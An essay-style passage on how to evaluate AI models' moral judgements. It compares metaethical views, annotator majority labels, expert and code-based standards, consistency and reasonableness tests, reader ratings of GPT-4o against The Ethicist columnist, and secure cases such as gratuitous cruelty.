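Suppose researchers ask a large, representative sample whether parents may read a 15-year-old's diary out of curiosity. 70% say it is fine and 30% say it is wrong. A model says it is wrong. Scored against the majority label, the model fails. Whether it is mistaken depends on the metaethical view:

| View | Could the model be right? | What the split shows |
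|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes, if reading the diary is wrong whatever people think | Some evidence for the majority, if people judge reliably and independently |
| Relativism based on majority opinion | No | The answer for this population |
| Relativism based on a culture's deeper principles | Yes, if its principles about privacy rule this out | That some people are misapplying those principles |
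| Expressivism | Yes, in the eyes of anyone who shares the disapproval | Which attitude is more common |
| Error theory | No, because no act is objectively wrong | Nothing about right and wrong |

A poll can directly show whether a moral judgement is right only under a form of relativism in which majority opinion determines what is right. This is one of the least attractive forms of relativism because it implies that reformers are wrong whenever most people disagree with them.

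A realist can treat the poll as evidence, but its strength depends heavily on assumptions about the respondents. Suppose 100 people split 70 to 30, each independently has a 60% chance of being right, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The majority leads by 40 votes, so the odds that it is right are (0.6/0.4)⁴⁰, or about 11 million to one. If a common prejudice reduces each person's chance of being right to 40%, the same split favours the minority by the same odds.

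People's errors are also probably correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, a sample of 100 carries about as much information as five independent people. The lead then counts as about two votes, and the odds fall to roughly two to one. To choose between these calculations, we would need to know how reliable people are on moral questions, and we can't learn that from the poll.

### Which standard should a model meet?

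LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no one can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. They object to using moral dilemmas as test questions, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Philosophers compare versions of such a case to find out which differences matter morally, so the cases don't come with correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni also think that AI researchers tend to assume that ethics is objective. They would prefer researchers to talk about values, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

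Naming the values a model is scored against would make many scores clearer, but it doesn't show that the model should follow those values, since a model can faithfully follow a bigot's. Researchers can still identify particular mistakes without a complete measure of ethics, just as a driving examiner can fail someone for running a red light without a complete theory of good driving.

Researchers can score a model against at least five practical standards. One is the judgement of a named population. This gives the score a clear meaning, which others can check by polling the same population again, and gives the people who will live with a system some say in how it behaves. Its main flaw is that a model scores higher for sharing the population's prejudices.

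Majority labels can also contradict one another. Suppose three annotators agree that the woman who missed the birthday dinner wronged her friend only if she had promised to come and could easily have gone.

| | Had she promised? | Could she easily have gone? | Did she wrong her friend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | yes | no |
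| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even when each annotator is consistent, the majority can accept two conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Snoswell and colleagues say that combining a population's judgements is very likely to produce inconsistent or unreasonable results. This seems too strong, because the result they cite from List and Pettit shows only that no method meeting certain plausible requirements can always avoid inconsistency. It doesn't show how often inconsistency occurs.

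Expert judgement is a better standard for questions about what a moral theory implies, because experts know the theories and are practised at noticing when an argument doesn't work. Kierans and colleagues want experts from several traditions to help build datasets of the norms each theory endorses and how those norms apply. Experts have much less authority on which theory is correct, because they disagree about it. Choosing a panel of utilitarians or Kantians decides some of the answers in advance, and rubrics written by philosophers can have the same problem.

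A written code lets anyone look up the rule behind a verdict. For TenetBench, Anichkov and colleagues had a model judge answers against clauses of professional codes. When they replaced each clause with one from another profession's code, 91.3% of the breaches the model had found disappeared, which suggests that it was applying the clause rather than a moral standard of its own. In the diary case, the model could cite the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which prohibits arbitrary interference with a child's privacy. But a code covers only some questions, and it can be unjust, as American laws requiring the return of escaped slaves were. Codes can also be hard to use for testing text. A text could breach only 155 of the 745 clauses that Anichkov and colleagues examined.

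Clausen and colleagues favour consistency, partly because researchers can test it without knowing which verdict is right. They can check whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is reworded, or whether it correctly applies a theory they specify. If a model judges it wrong to read a teenager's diary but acceptable to read a spouse's for the same reason, it should be able to name a relevant difference. Consistency tests can also reveal a cultural bias. Clausen and colleagues cite work by Rao and colleagues, who found that models reasoned inconsistently when told to follow a policy that conflicted with Western values. The main weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. For example, a model that always favoured the more powerful person would do very well on these tests.

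Snoswell and colleagues prefer to ask whether a model is reasonable. They draw on Rawls's idea of reasonable pluralism, which is that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions even when they argue in good faith. In their account, a reasonable agent:

- reaches verdicts within an acceptable range;
- can justify them with adequate reasons;
- treats morally similar situations consistently;
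- makes reasonable mistakes.

We ask something similar of other people. We can work with a colleague who disagrees with us about diaries if we understand their reasons and can predict how they will act. A model could meet this standard with either verdict about the diary.

Deciding which answers are acceptable is difficult. The number of people who hold a view doesn't show whether it is acceptable, because 30% of people may share a prejudice, while a view held by 2% may have excellent arguments behind it. If researchers set the range of acceptable answers themselves, they must rely on their own moral judgement, and a very wide range would let almost any model pass. Existing work offers little help. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, but elsewhere they describe the question of an acceptable range as untouched.

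### Rating a model against a newspaper ethicist

Some researchers ask people to rate a model's advice instead of scoring it against an answer key. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

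The article also describes a study by Terwiesch and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 dilemmas from the column that it hadn't seen. University students, ethics experts and 100 people recruited online rated the value of its advice and Appiah's, and the study found no significant difference between the two.

These results are good evidence that people find a model's advice at least as convincing as a respected ethicist's, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right, because a reader who rates advice as "correct" is reporting their own opinion of it. If Appiah gave a correct but unpopular answer, readers who shared the popular mistake would rate him lower than a model that repeated it. In the article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that someone who reads quickly may reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought, and he sees no reason to trust the average crowdworker over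 Appiah.

Style can also affect how people rate advice. Terwiesch says that a persuasive adviser can persuade people that its ethical advice is good. The ethics experts may have been harder to impress, but similar ratings don't show that GPT-4 and Appiah recommended the same actions or had equally good reasons.

Researchers could test whether people's ratings of advice reflect its quality by planting mistakes in well-written answers. One answer might ignore a decisive fact, while another might reach a conclusion that doesn't follow from its reasons. If people reliably rated these answers lower, their ratings would be decent evidence of good advice. Otherwise, the ratings would mostly measure how well the advice was written.

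### Are some moral judgements secure enough to count as errors?

Snoswell and colleagues say that moral ground truth is generally unattainable "outside of extreme cases". Gratuitous cruelty is a good candidate for such a case, for example if a model says there is nothing wrong with setting fire to a cat for fun.

A realist can say that this verdict is simply false, and many realists are more confident of that than of any argument against moral truth. A relativist can call it false by the standards of the user's culture and almost every other, but must accept that it might be true relative to a culture that really endorsed such cruelty. An expressivist can call the verdict mistaken as a way of condemning the act, and can also condemn any culture that approves of the act.

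Error theorists have the most difficulty faulting the model's answer, because they agree that the act isn't objectively wrong. But Mackie didn't think people should give up morality. He saw it as something people make, partly to counteract their limited sympathy for others. Error theorists therefore have practical reasons to treat the answer as a serious failure. Supporters of all these views can count it against the model, so researchers can test for such answers without settling the metaethical dispute.

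An average score can hide serious moral errors. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to Delphi's website found it fairly easy to get racist, sexist or pro-genocidal verdicts, and that the site added a disclaimer within days. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi could make mistakes that people rarely make, such as approving of genocide that creates jobs, and say that such trade-offs were under-represented in its training data. Delphi's score of 92.8% gave little warning of these errors. It would be better to report clear moral errors separately, because approving of genocide is much worse than disagreeing with annotators about table manners. Avoiding such errors is only a minimum requirement, since most of these cases should be easy.

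Choosing the secure cases is harder, because wide agreement isn't enough. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who observed that a belief nearly everyone holds in one age can seem absurd in the next. Many defenders of slavery, who might have called their view secure, profited from it and ignored the judgement of the people they enslaved. A judgement is more secure if people still hold it when they know the facts, have nothing to gain, and listen to those affected. It is also more secure if rival moral theories support it for different reasons. Condemning cruelty to the cat does well on these tests. A utilitarian objects to the pain and a virtue ethicist to the character of someone who enjoys causing it, while Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people more callous towards one another.

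Jiang and colleagues are optimistic about finding more judgements of this kind. They cite research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that finds important similarities between people's moral systems, and suggest that it may be possible to teach AI systems moral universals. But some of this agreement may be too abstract to settle real cases. Calling cruelty "gratuitous" implies that there is no good reason for it, and people who agree that gratuitous cruelty is wrong still disagree about whether bullfighting and factory farming qualify. Researchers have good reason to mark a model down if it approves of torturing a cat for fun. If they also mark it down for its verdict on bullfighting, they are taking a side in a moral dispute and should defend that choice.
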